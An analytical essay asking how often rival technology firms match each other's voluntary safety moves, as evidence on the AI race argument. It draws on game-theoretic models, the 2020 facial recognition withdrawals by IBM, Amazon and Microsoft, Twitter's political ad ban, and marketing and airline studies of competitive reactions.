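# How Often Competitors Match Each Other's Safety Moves in Technology Industries

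## The race argument and what it assumes about rivals

A safety move is a change in which a firm accepts some loss to reduce harm from its product or research before any law requires it to. For example, a drug maker might withdraw a medicine after reports of side effects, a carmaker might fit a new restraint as standard equipment, or an AI company might delay a model until its safeguards are ready. How much good the move does depends a great deal on the firm's main rivals, the companies that together hold most of the rest of the market. If they follow, the whole industry becomes safer and the first mover gives up little, but if they don't, customers may buy the riskier product elsewhere.

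In artificial intelligence, this concern has become the race argument, the claim that a firm cannot risk being cautious because its rivals will overtake it. The argument is that a cautious company loses time or sales, and its rivals notice that it has slowed. They then continue as before or take over the position it has given up. Total risk therefore does not fall and may even rise, because the most careful company now has less influence over how the technology develops.

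The first step of the race argument, that safety measures can put a company at a disadvantage, is the easiest to defend. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list the disadvantages: extra testing, limits on performance, lucrative systems that a company declines to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage. A company that arrives first can lock in customers and secure scarce data and talent. But the three researchers concede that this advantage may not exist in AI, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When speed is worth less, companies gain less by skimping on safety. The researchers present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

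Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the race argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules for managing catastrophic risk. It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for, so the passage is a forecast of how rivals would behave. An executive had made a similar argument in February 2026, when the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Semafor quotes the executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

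The view is common well beyond one company. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms signed a petition asking Washington to support an international means of slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), commits his company to admit outside evaluators whether or not anyone else does, but says that common limits on the pace of progress need coordination. So even some people who accept the race argument think a company can take certain safety measures alone without falling too far behind.

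### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the race argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety by 0.1 helps a team as much as becoming 0.1 more capable.

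The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a sliver ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra ε of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. Gain and price balance at s = µ/(en), and the team takes full precautions if that figure comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 1, so that the full range of safety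 counts for as much in the race as the full range of capability, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column. More teams also raise it here, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

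The effect of information surprised the authors. The race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a close second does the same. But a leader with a big enough lead takes full precautions, since the runner-up would gain too little from chasing it to justify the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues derived these results from a model, not from observing companies. They assume that every team maximises its expected utility and that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might get there if each reduced its safety a little in response to the others. A team in the model cannot overlook what a rival has done or take three years to react. The model is therefore not evidence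 that rivals will respond to each other, because it assumes that they do.

Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a promise to pause if others pause requires a company to act on ambiguous, game-theoretic evidence about its competitors. He doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Much of the disagreement about racing is over which of two simple games the companies are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma, though that view concerns states more than firms. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first and its rival's second. The numbers show only how each firm ranks the outcomes.

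| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The firm scores higher by racing whether its rival is cautious (4 versus 3) or races (2 versus 0). The same is true for the rival, so both race and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by being cautious. Swapping the 3s and 4s would make each firm prefer shared caution to a solitary lead.

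| Assurance game | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, a firm does best by matching its rival, racing if the rival races and being cautious if the rival is cautious. A firm races here because it doubts that its rival will be cautious, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

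Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes up arguments by Katzke and Futerman, and separately by Young, that states face the assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma), because a race raises the danger of war and loss of control for everybody, including the winner. The answer may also depend on the move. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. Anthropic has in effect declared assurance-game preferences for one scenario. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match their precautions and to delay its own models until it does.

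Askell and colleagues turn the contrast into a condition. Let p be the probability that the firm assigns to its rival's being cautious. Caution is rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the firm's payoff from shared caution, b from caution that the rival does not return, c from racing past a cautious rival, and d from racing on both sides. Five things therefore make cooperation more likely:

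- **High trust:** the firm thinks it likelier that others will cooperate (a higher p).
- **Shared upside:** it expects more from mutual caution (a higher a).
- **Low exposure:** it loses less if its caution goes unreturned (a higher b).
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by racing past a cautious rival (a lower c).
- **Shared downside:** it expects a general race to turn out worse (a lower d).

With the numbers in the assurance table, the firm should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. If the payoff for unreturned caution rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma table, no probability is high enough to justify caution, so trust alone cannot help and the payoffs have to change. Irving proposes that a company stop training its most advanced models and start again if its pause does not lead others to pause. Being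 able to restart limits what the company can lose.

The value of p is a question of fact, though people who make the race argument usually assume that it is close to zero. Past safety moves in other industries are one of the few sources for an estimate, but Askell and colleagues give a reason to treat that record carefully. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize these companies for much of the harm they cause. A drug maker that follows a rival's lead may therefore be responding to those pressures as much as to the rival, and Askell and colleagues judge the pressures to be weaker in AI. They also note that single-round tables like the two above tend to be too pessimistic, because companies that compete repeatedly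 can reward caution and punish its absence.

### Answering a speed-up and exploiting a slowdown

People who make the race argument often conflate the claim that companies speed up when a competitor speeds up with the claim that they take advantage when a competitor slows down. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, because a company could lose its position when a competitor speeds up but can keep it while taking fewer risks when a competitor slows down.

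The assumptions of the Armstrong model support the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through the case of one team that commits to extra caution, but the algebra is short. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and µ and e are both 1, each settles on a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Suppose one team then publicly commits to 0.6.

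- If the other team stays at 0.5, it wins about 60 percent of the time and the risk falls to 46 percent.
- If it cuts its safety to 0.4 to press its advantage, the risk climbs to 54 percent.
- If it raises its safety to about 0.56, the risk falls to 42 percent.

The rival's best reply is the last of these. It already wins more often than before, so it has more to gain from an AI that works when it wins. The cautious team also ends up better off than it began, though it would have lost slightly if its rival had changed nothing. So in this one setting, the famous model of a race to the bottom predicts that a rival will partly match a cautious move. The model is stylised and has a single prize, however, and a market where firms compete for customers could behave quite differently.

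A little evidence comes from observing how people play instead of assuming that they play optimally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each further round.

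Players often chose Unsafe, even where the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent. They chose it more often after their opponent had, which fits the claim about speed-ups. But a Safe choice by the opponent made players more likely to switch to Safe, and players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks than players who were behind. This is close to the opposite of exploiting a rival's caution. It suggests that a cautious company's own fear of falling behind may be as much of a danger to it as a rival taking advantage of its caution.

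The study deserves only modest weight. Neither of its pre-registered hypotheses was supported, the patterns described here come from exploratory analysis, and the participants were volunteers in a game who, unlike company executives, did not answer to shareholders. Still, it recorded how people responded, whereas the older model assumes their responses.

A safety move goes unanswered when no main rival makes a comparable one. A rival exploits the move when it expands into what the first company gave up, or speeds up because of the move. Either can happen without the other. If a company withdraws a product, one competitor may do the same while another signs up the abandoned customers. A move may also go unanswered without any rival exploiting it.

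The race argument's conclusion that total risk does not fall depends on how rivals and customers respond. If every product in a market is equally dangerous and a firm with 30 percent of sales removes the hazard from its own, harm falls by 30 percent as long as rivals change nothing and no customers leave. If half the firm's customers switch to the unchanged products, harm falls by 15 percent. The benefit disappears only if all of them switch, and for harm to rise, rivals must gain more sales than the firm lost or make their products more dangerous.

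Anthropic's version of the argument does not quite fit this arithmetic because it concerns a contest for the lead, in which a company that falls behind may lose influence over how the others behave. A company that pauses can fall behind even if its rivals don't speed up, provided they keep going for long enough. How long that takes depends on the size of the company's lead and the length of its pause.

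## How to tell whether a move was answered

Suppose a company withdraws a risky product and one of its five competitors does the same eighteen months later. One observer could call that a response, while another could say the industry ignored the move. An estimate of how often rivals follow therefore needs counting rules that are set before anyone looks at the cases.

### The counting rules

A case counts only if a firm gave something up to make a safety move before any law required it. The count excludes announcements that change nothing, because rivals can copy them without giving anything up, and including them would make matching look more common than it is. It also excludes moves required by law, because firms that meet a new rule by the same deadline can seem to follow one another when they are all obeying the regulator.

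Each case then has one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What rivals did within two years |
|---|---|
| Matched | Rivals holding at least half of the remaining market made a comparable move, before any law required it |
| Partly matched | At least one main rival followed, but too few did for a match, or they adopted a weaker version |
| Unanswered | No main rival made a comparable move |

For example, say the first mover has 20 percent of a market and its three rivals have 40, 25 and 15 percent. The rivals hold 80 percent in total, so a match requires rivals with half of that, or 40 percent, to follow. The largest rival alone is enough, and so are the two smaller ones together. If only the rival with 25 percent follows, the move is partly matched. Raising the threshold from half to two-thirds would turn the first two cases into partial matches, but it would not make any move unanswered. The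 number of unanswered moves depends instead on who counts as a main rival and what counts as comparable.

Only a response from a main rival should count as an answer. If a response from any competitor counted, however small the firm, almost every move in a crowded industry would count as answered. The market should consist of the products a customer could buy instead, because those determine whether the hazard persists after one firm stops selling.

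A two-year window gives a manufacturer time to redesign a part or a supplier time to finish its contracts. If the window were one month, slow engineering would look like indifference, while over ten years many safeguards would count as matched only because they had become cheap. Rivals have until 2028 to match a move made in 2026, so until then an unmatched move can only be described as not matched yet.

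Each outcome also has two yes-or-no marks. "Exploited" records whether a main rival took advantage of the move, and "compelled" records whether rivals changed only when a regulator or court made them. Counting compelled changes as matches would attribute the effects of regulation to competition. Exploitation is marked separately because a rival that does nothing and a rival that takes advantage both leave a move unanswered, and the race argument depends heavily on which of the two happened.

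### Facial recognition in June 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

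CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) lists five specialist vendors that intended to keep their police customers: Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient. Whether IBM's move was answered therefore depends on which of these companies were its rivals.

| Who counts as a rival | Who followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud firms selling facial recognition (Amazon, Microsoft) | Both | Matched |
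| All vendors, large and small | Amazon and Microsoft | Partly matched |
| The main suppliers to US police (Clearview, NEC, Cognitec) | None clearly | Unanswered |

Amazon and Microsoft, the two followers, had far fewer law-enforcement customers than Clearview and NEC. *Tech giants face off with police* reports that Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada and that NEC licensed its software to 20 agencies. CPO Magazine's *U.S. protests have caused tech giants to rethink sales of facial recognition* puts Amazon's law-enforcement customers at one and Microsoft's at zero. Some of Clearview's accounts were free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*, but even without Clearview, NEC had 20 customers to the followers' one.

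A police department that can't use Rekognition can turn to NEC or Clearview, so the police market is the right one for judging whether the hazard persisted. In that market, rivals didn't match the move, or at best matched it in part. A partial match is arguable because Cognitec told CNN that it had stopped offering a product that let officers identify suspects in the field, although its website still listed the product. If Cognitec did this because of IBM, a main rival had adopted a weaker version of the move. The cloud market is still useful for judging whether large technology companies react to one another.

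Amazon and Microsoft matched IBM's move on facial recognition only if the measure is sales to police. IBM stopped marketing the product to any customer, though it continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon and Microsoft restricted police use but kept their other customers, a weaker step than IBM's full exit.

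The case also barely meets the cost condition. IBM's work with police had gone no further than a short test in New York, according to CPO Magazine, and Microsoft promised not to start something it wasn't already doing. Both companies gave up mostly future sales. June 2020 is therefore weak evidence about what rivals do when following is expensive.

The three withdrawals left little for anyone to exploit. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, an Amazon customer, ended its facial recognition programme on 10 June 2020. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement paid Clearview $224,000 in mid-August, according to a list of headlines from Biometric Update, but nothing connects the purchase to the withdrawals. The case is therefore marked "no" for whether anyone exploited the withdrawals, though the evidence is thin.

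"Compelled" is also marked "no" at the national level because Congress has passed no general ban on police use of facial recognition, although San Francisco and Boston had banned the technology by mid-2020. In September 2026, five Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

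### Whether Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM or the protests

A common cause is an outside event that pushes several firms to act at once, so that they seem to follow one another. The protests after Floyd's murder are an obvious candidate. IBM named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor in its letter. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not say why it acted when it did.

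Pressure had also been building for much longer. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* describes years of lobbying by civil society groups and investors, and credits research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji on racial and gender bias in the software. Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* reports that Axon, the largest US seller of police body cameras, publicly opposed facial recognition in 2019. Fox News' *Following Amazon, Microsoft will no longer sell facial-recognition software to police* (2020) quotes Smith as saying that Microsoft had been "focused on this issue for two years".

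The timing nevertheless suggests that IBM influenced the other two companies. None of the three acted in the two weeks after Floyd's death, and then Amazon and Microsoft both acted within three days of IBM's letter. If each had picked a day at random from the four weeks after his death, the chance of both landing in those three days would have been (3/28)², or about 1 percent. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because companies don't choose days at random and public attention was near its height in early June. Reporters were also asking each company where it stood, and Smith made his pledge in answer to such a question.

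He was certainly aware of IBM's move. City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police* quotes him as saying, "I think it's important to see what IBM has done." Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* adds that he thought the three companies' moves would be less effective if others didn't make similar ones. So IBM probably affected when Amazon and Microsoft acted. It is much harder to say whether they would have acted within two years anyway, though it seems quite likely given the pressure on them.

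The specialist vendors are a useful comparison because they saw the same protests and the same letter from IBM but kept selling facial recognition. Neither the protests nor IBM's example was enough to stop companies with a lot to lose. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that facial recognition was "their bread and butter".

The same checks work in other cases, though none is decisive alone. A common cause of the moves is more plausible if rivals had begun to change before the first move, or if firms outside the market changed at the same time. It is less plausible if rivals cite the first mover, or if they act where the outside event had little effect.

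Common causes such as public pressure produce matches that would have happened without the first mover, so the share of moves that rivals matched overstates how often one firm's caution changes another's behaviour. When a rival does nothing despite both the move and the public pressure, its inaction is stronger evidence that it acts independently than it would be without that pressure.

### What became of the three pledges

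WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* reports that Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still included the moratorium. It covers police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. The terms also set conditions, such as training and public disclosure, for law enforcement agencies that use the feature in criminal investigations, which suggests that the moratorium does not cover every agency.

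The limits of Amazon's Rekognition moratorium have caused disputes. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons and explosives in images. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium and pointed out that the software does much besides comparing faces. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British police. Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise.

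Microsoft went further than its original pledge. From 2022, it made all new customers apply for access to its facial recognition functions, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the service still prohibited use by or for US police departments, and prohibited police anywhere from using real-time recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. But it allowed some law-enforcement uses, such as identifying a suspect already in custody for a prosecution, where a government authority had specifically authorised it.

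IBM, the first mover, has the weakest record. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform whose final stage includes "facial matching for law enforcement", as Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract runs until June 2028, according to a notice from the Home Office (2023). The system compares one face with many stored images, the type of matching that IBM itself described in September 2020 as most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM denies breaking its pledge, arguing that the platform is not general-purpose and cannot take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. The denial fits the literal wording of the 2020 letter better than what most readers would have taken the letter to promise.

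IBM signed the contract about a year after the two-year window closed, so it does not change the outcome of the case, which records only what rivals did within the window. Later reversals need a separate note. Clearview is still a government supplier. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview's software months before publishing a notice that sought six accounts for missing-person investigations.

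### Twitter's ban on political advertising

A rival can reply to a move without matching it. In 2019 Twitter announced that it would stop selling political ads. Google responded by limiting how advertisers could target election ads, but kept selling them. Facebook publicly refused to follow and defended its policy.

A reaction alone does not count as an answer. Facebook reacted to Twitter's ban but left its own product unchanged, so it did not match the move even in part. Google's change is harder to classify. It limited narrow targeting, which lets a campaign show a misleading claim only to the people most likely to believe it. This addressed some of the same harm as the ban. Google's change was therefore a weaker version of Twitter's move, and the case is partly matched. Someone who thinks only an end to sales is comparable with a ban would call the case unanswered.

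Facebook's refusal shows that it carried on as before. Exploitation would mean expanding to win the advertisers that Twitter had turned away, and the refusal is not evidence of that.

### Counting moves and counting pairs

The results for these two cases vary widely with the unit of counting. This comparison uses the broad reading of the facial recognition case, in which IBM's rivals were Amazon, Microsoft and the five vendors that CNN listed, and counts Google and Facebook as Twitter's rivals.

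| Move | Rivals that followed, at least in part | Rivals that did not | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | 2 | 5 | Partly matched |
| Twitter, 2019 | 1 | 1 | Partly matched |
| Total | 3 | 6 | None of 2 moves unanswered |

The unanswered share is zero when counted by move, but six out of nine, or 67 percent, when counted by pair of move and rival. Both figures are correct. The count by move is the one a company needs if it wants to know whether it will be the only one to act, but a company worried about one particular competitor needs the count by pair, since another firm's decision to follow does not help it much if that competitor carries on as before.

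Counting by pair gives crowded markets more weight, so IBM's move counts three and a half times as much as Twitter's in the example. It also overstates the amount of evidence. The seven companies in the facial recognition case were all reacting to the same letter during the same protests, so their decisions are not seven independent observations. An estimate of how often moves go unanswered should therefore count by move first and use pairs as a check.

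## Whether rivals notice a move and choose to react

*Competitive Pressure* (Zucchini and Kretschmer, 2011) sets out the standard account in competitive dynamics, the branch of management studies concerned with how firms act and react. A firm responds to a rival's move only if it is aware of the move, motivated to respond and capable of responding. If each condition held four times in five for a safety move, independently of the others, a rival would respond only about half the time.

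All three conditions were present when Schick launched its Quattro razor with a $120 million advertising budget. Gillette was almost certain to notice it, depended heavily on shaving products and had ample resources. According to LibreTexts' *Responding to Competitors' Moves*, Gillette brought out two razors of its own a month before the Quattro was due. Kmart, by contrast, received early internal warnings about Walmart, but its executives did not take the threat seriously until much later.

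### What stops a response

Only 23 percent of businesses learn of a competitor's innovation in time to prepare a response before launch, according to SmartCompany's report on a McKinsey survey of more than 1,800 senior executives. Secrecy should matter less for safety moves, since a company usually wants credit for them. But a safeguard inside a product, or a decision not to launch something, is hard for rivals to notice unless the company announces it.

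Managers can also see what a rival does without realising it is a response to them. In *Perceiving Competitive Reactions* (1996), Montgomery and Clark asked teams in a business simulation to report their own reactions to competitors and to say whether competitors had reacted to them. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports that the teams missed 79 percent of the reactions. A company that makes a safety move could therefore believe it is acting alone when a rival has responded.

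A firm that notices a rival's move still needs a reason to respond, most obviously lost sales. *How Buyer Engagement Influences Rivals’ Attack-Response Dynamics* (2019), a theoretical paper, argues that firms retaliate when a rival's move wins over buyers and do nothing when buyers ignore it. Companies also assess few alternatives when deciding how to respond, according to McKinsey's *How companies can understand competitors’ moves*, so they may never consider copying a safety move.

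Andrevski and Miller (2020) argue in *Forbearance* that firms often choose not to respond even when they know about an attack and could counter it, because they are considering other rivals, long-term relations or their overall strategy. The paper offers propositions for others to test, so it explains how restraint could arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

A rival's ability to match a move depends on what the response would require. PepsiCo took fifteen months to copy Vanilla Coke, which required only a new flavour, and a safeguard that requires new parts could easily take longer. Some firms can't follow without giving up their main business, as was true of the specialist vendors that kept selling facial recognition to police in 2020.

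### How often rivals react to ordinary moves

Supermarkets provide some of the best data on how often firms react. In *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion* (2002), Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues tracked up to three leading brands in each of 442 Dutch product categories weekly for four years. For each pair of brands, they built a statistical model that forecast one brand's prices and advertising from the past behaviour of both. They then added an unexpected price promotion or burst of advertising by the other brand and measured how much the forecast changed. If the change was too small to distinguish from chance, they recorded no reaction.

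In the table below, retaliation means the rival promoted or advertised more, and accommodation means it promoted or advertised less. The figures cover short-run reactions.

| Attack and possible reaction | No reaction | Retaliation | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, answered with promotion | 53.7% | 30.4% | 15.9% |
| Promotion, answered with advertising | 85.1% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Advertising, answered with promotion | 68.3% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
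| Advertising, answered with advertising (regular advertisers only) | 53.5% | 37.0% | 9.5% |

Steenkamp and colleagues also found that, among brands that advertised regularly and so had the means to respond, 53.5 percent of advertising attacks drew no advertising in reply, almost the same share as for promotions. Their overall figure is higher, at 82.5 percent, because it counts brands that rarely or never advertised as not reacting.

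More than 91 percent of promotions led to no long-run change in a rival's own promotions. This matters for safety because a rival that adopts a safeguard for a month and then drops it does little to reduce harm.

The brands had good reason to be passive. About 60 percent of promotions had no measurable effect on the rival's sales, and the rest helped the rival about as often as they hurt it. When an attack did hurt, retaliating raised the defending brand's sales in only 17 percent of cases. *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (2005), the published version of the study, concludes that passivity is often a sound strategy.

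These rates are for pairs of brands, so they don't directly show how often all rivals leave a move unmatched. Only retaliation resembles matching, since an accommodating rival moves the opposite way. The rival therefore did not match the promotion in 69.6 percent of pairs. If an attacker has two main rivals that decide independently, the chance that neither matches is 0.696², or about 48 percent. That chance rises toward 70 percent the more alike the two rivals behave.

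The method probably overstates passivity. Noise can hide a small reaction, and a brand that retaliates one year and accommodates the next may look passive over four years. Other research has found more frequent responses. Gatignon, Robertson and Fein (1995) note in *Incumbent Defense Strategies Against New Product Entry* that earlier studies had found inaction to be the norm but covered only entry by start-up businesses. Bowman and Gatignon looked at a broader set of new products and found that 60.2 percent of incumbents responded.

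### How often managers think ahead

The race argument assumes that a firm foresees how its rivals will react and therefore forgoes caution. Montgomery, Moore and Urbany tested how often managers reason about rivals' reactions. In their first study, MBA students interviewed 101 managers about a recent price change or new product and asked what the key considerations had been. Only 5 percent of those who discussed prices, and 2 percent of those who discussed new products, mentioned how competitors might react. When asked what they would consider in a similar decision today, 18 percent of the pricing group and 5 percent of the new-product group mentioned it.

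The second study put 47 executives in a simulated market where competitors' choices were certain to affect their results. The executives mentioned rivals' expected reactions in 17 percent of answers about cutting prices, 4 percent about choosing a market and none about raising the advertising budget. Across both studies, 6 percent of managers mentioned rivals' future reactions, while 56 percent mentioned rivals' past or current behaviour and 89 percent internal matters such as costs and capacity.

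Montgomery and colleagues then asked 96 other managers to explain the pattern. Fifty-eight percent cited uncertainty about competitors that research could not resolve, and 81 percent cited their firms' decision-making culture, such as the need to justify choices internally. Only 2 percent said that competitors had little effect on one another. Managers seem to believe that rivals matter but that predicting them isn't worth the effort.

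A manager might think about rivals' reactions without mentioning them in an interview, so 6 percent is probably too low. Even so, the results support Irving's doubt that companies act on game-theoretic evidence about their competitors. They also make it look less likely that a firm would plan to exploit another firm's caution, although it can pick up customers the other firm abandons without any plan.

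### Which safety moves should draw a response

Two 1992 studies of US airlines identify features of a move that affect whether rivals respond. *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* (Chen, Smith and Grimm) found that a move drew more responses when it affected more competitors and when the markets it attacked mattered more to them. Large strategic moves, and moves that took a lot of effort to carry out, drew fewer and slower responses.

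Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, likewise found that airlines were less likely to ignore a move in a market they depended on. When they responded, they were more likely to match the move but took longer to do so. Gatignon and colleagues quote the explanation that such firms act "with deliberation and caution, for fear of precipitating escalation". Moves that the first airline could not easily undo generally had the opposite effect and were more likely to go unanswered, perhaps because retaliation is less useful when the attacker can't easily reverse the move.

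| Feature | Pattern in ordinary competition | Prediction for safety moves |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Price changes are easy to see and tend to draw more reactions | A public withdrawal draws more responses than an unannounced safeguard |
| Threat to core customers | Rivals respond more often when an important market is under attack | A safeguard that wins customers draws more responses than a withdrawal that gives them up |
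| Ease of imitation | Moves that take a lot of effort draw fewer and slower responses | A change of policy draws faster responses than a redesign |
| Reversibility | Moves that are hard to undo generally draw fewer responses | A temporary pause draws more responses than a permanent exit |

If rivals react more often to a reversible pause, some of those reactions could be attempts to overtake the firm while it waits. A permanent exit may be less likely to provoke retaliation, but also less likely to lead rivals to follow. The airline results don't show whether the reversible pause Irving recommends would persuade rivals to pause too.

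Rivals can see a product withdrawal and often copy it easily, but it doesn't threaten their sales and may send them customers. By contrast, an ordinary competitive attack takes customers from rivals, which gives them a reason to respond. In the Dutch data, brands retaliated more strongly the more a promotion hurt them, and less strongly if it helped them. This evidence suggests that when a firm stops selling a risky product, most rivals will carry on as before unless something other than lost sales pushes them to follow.

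The same data give some reason to doubt that rivals will rush to exploit the withdrawal. Brands retaliated less when an attack had helped their sales than when it had hurt them, even though retaliation succeeded far more often after a helpful attack. It did so in 64 percent of those cases, across promotions and advertising combined. Firms seem to respond more readily to a loss than to an opportunity, though a promotion that enlarges the whole market is only loosely comparable to a competitor's withdrawal.

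A safeguard is closer to an improvement in quality than to a price cut, and here the evidence from airlines is mixed:

- **Punctuality when a rival enters:** *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* found that established airlines became less punctual when Southwest, which was generally more punctual, entered their routes or threatened to.
- **Delays within an airline's control:** *Non-price competition in the US airline industry* found that airlines as a group did not respond to changes in their competitors' delays.
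- **Flight frequency:** Brueckner and Luo (2012), in *Measuring Strategic Firm Interaction in Product-Quality Choices*, found that in some cases airlines scheduled more flights when competitors did.

The finding about Southwest is the most worrying for a cautious firm. The researchers suggest that airlines were differentiating themselves, with one competing on quality and others on price. If the same happened with safety, a rival might respond to a safer product by making its own cheaper and riskier. But the airlines were reacting to a new competitor on the route, not to an existing one that had improved, and a low-fare entrant gives them reasons to cut costs regardless of its punctuality.

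The 2020 facial recognition case fits these predictions fairly well, because the firms that followed IBM's public announcement had little to lose by doing so, while the specialist vendors had a lot to lose. But it is a single case, and the protests could have produced the same pattern.

### Firms in a two- or three-way contest

The main objection to using these rates is that price cuts and advertisements are not safety moves, and that a few large companies competing for the lead watch each other much more closely than makers of toilet paper do. Some evidence supports the second point. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* found that established airlines cut fares on routes that Southwest seemed likely to enter, and that over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before Southwest began flying those routes.

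Zucchini and Kretschmer found that in German mobile telephony between 2005 and 2009, the more moves competitors had made since a firm's last one, the more new tariffs the firm introduced at once. Firms also reacted mainly to rivals of their own type, whether challengers or incumbents. The leading AI companies resemble each other at least as closely as the firms within each of those groups did. A firm might ignore one rival's safety move but respond after several, and a study that pairs each action with a single reaction would miss this.

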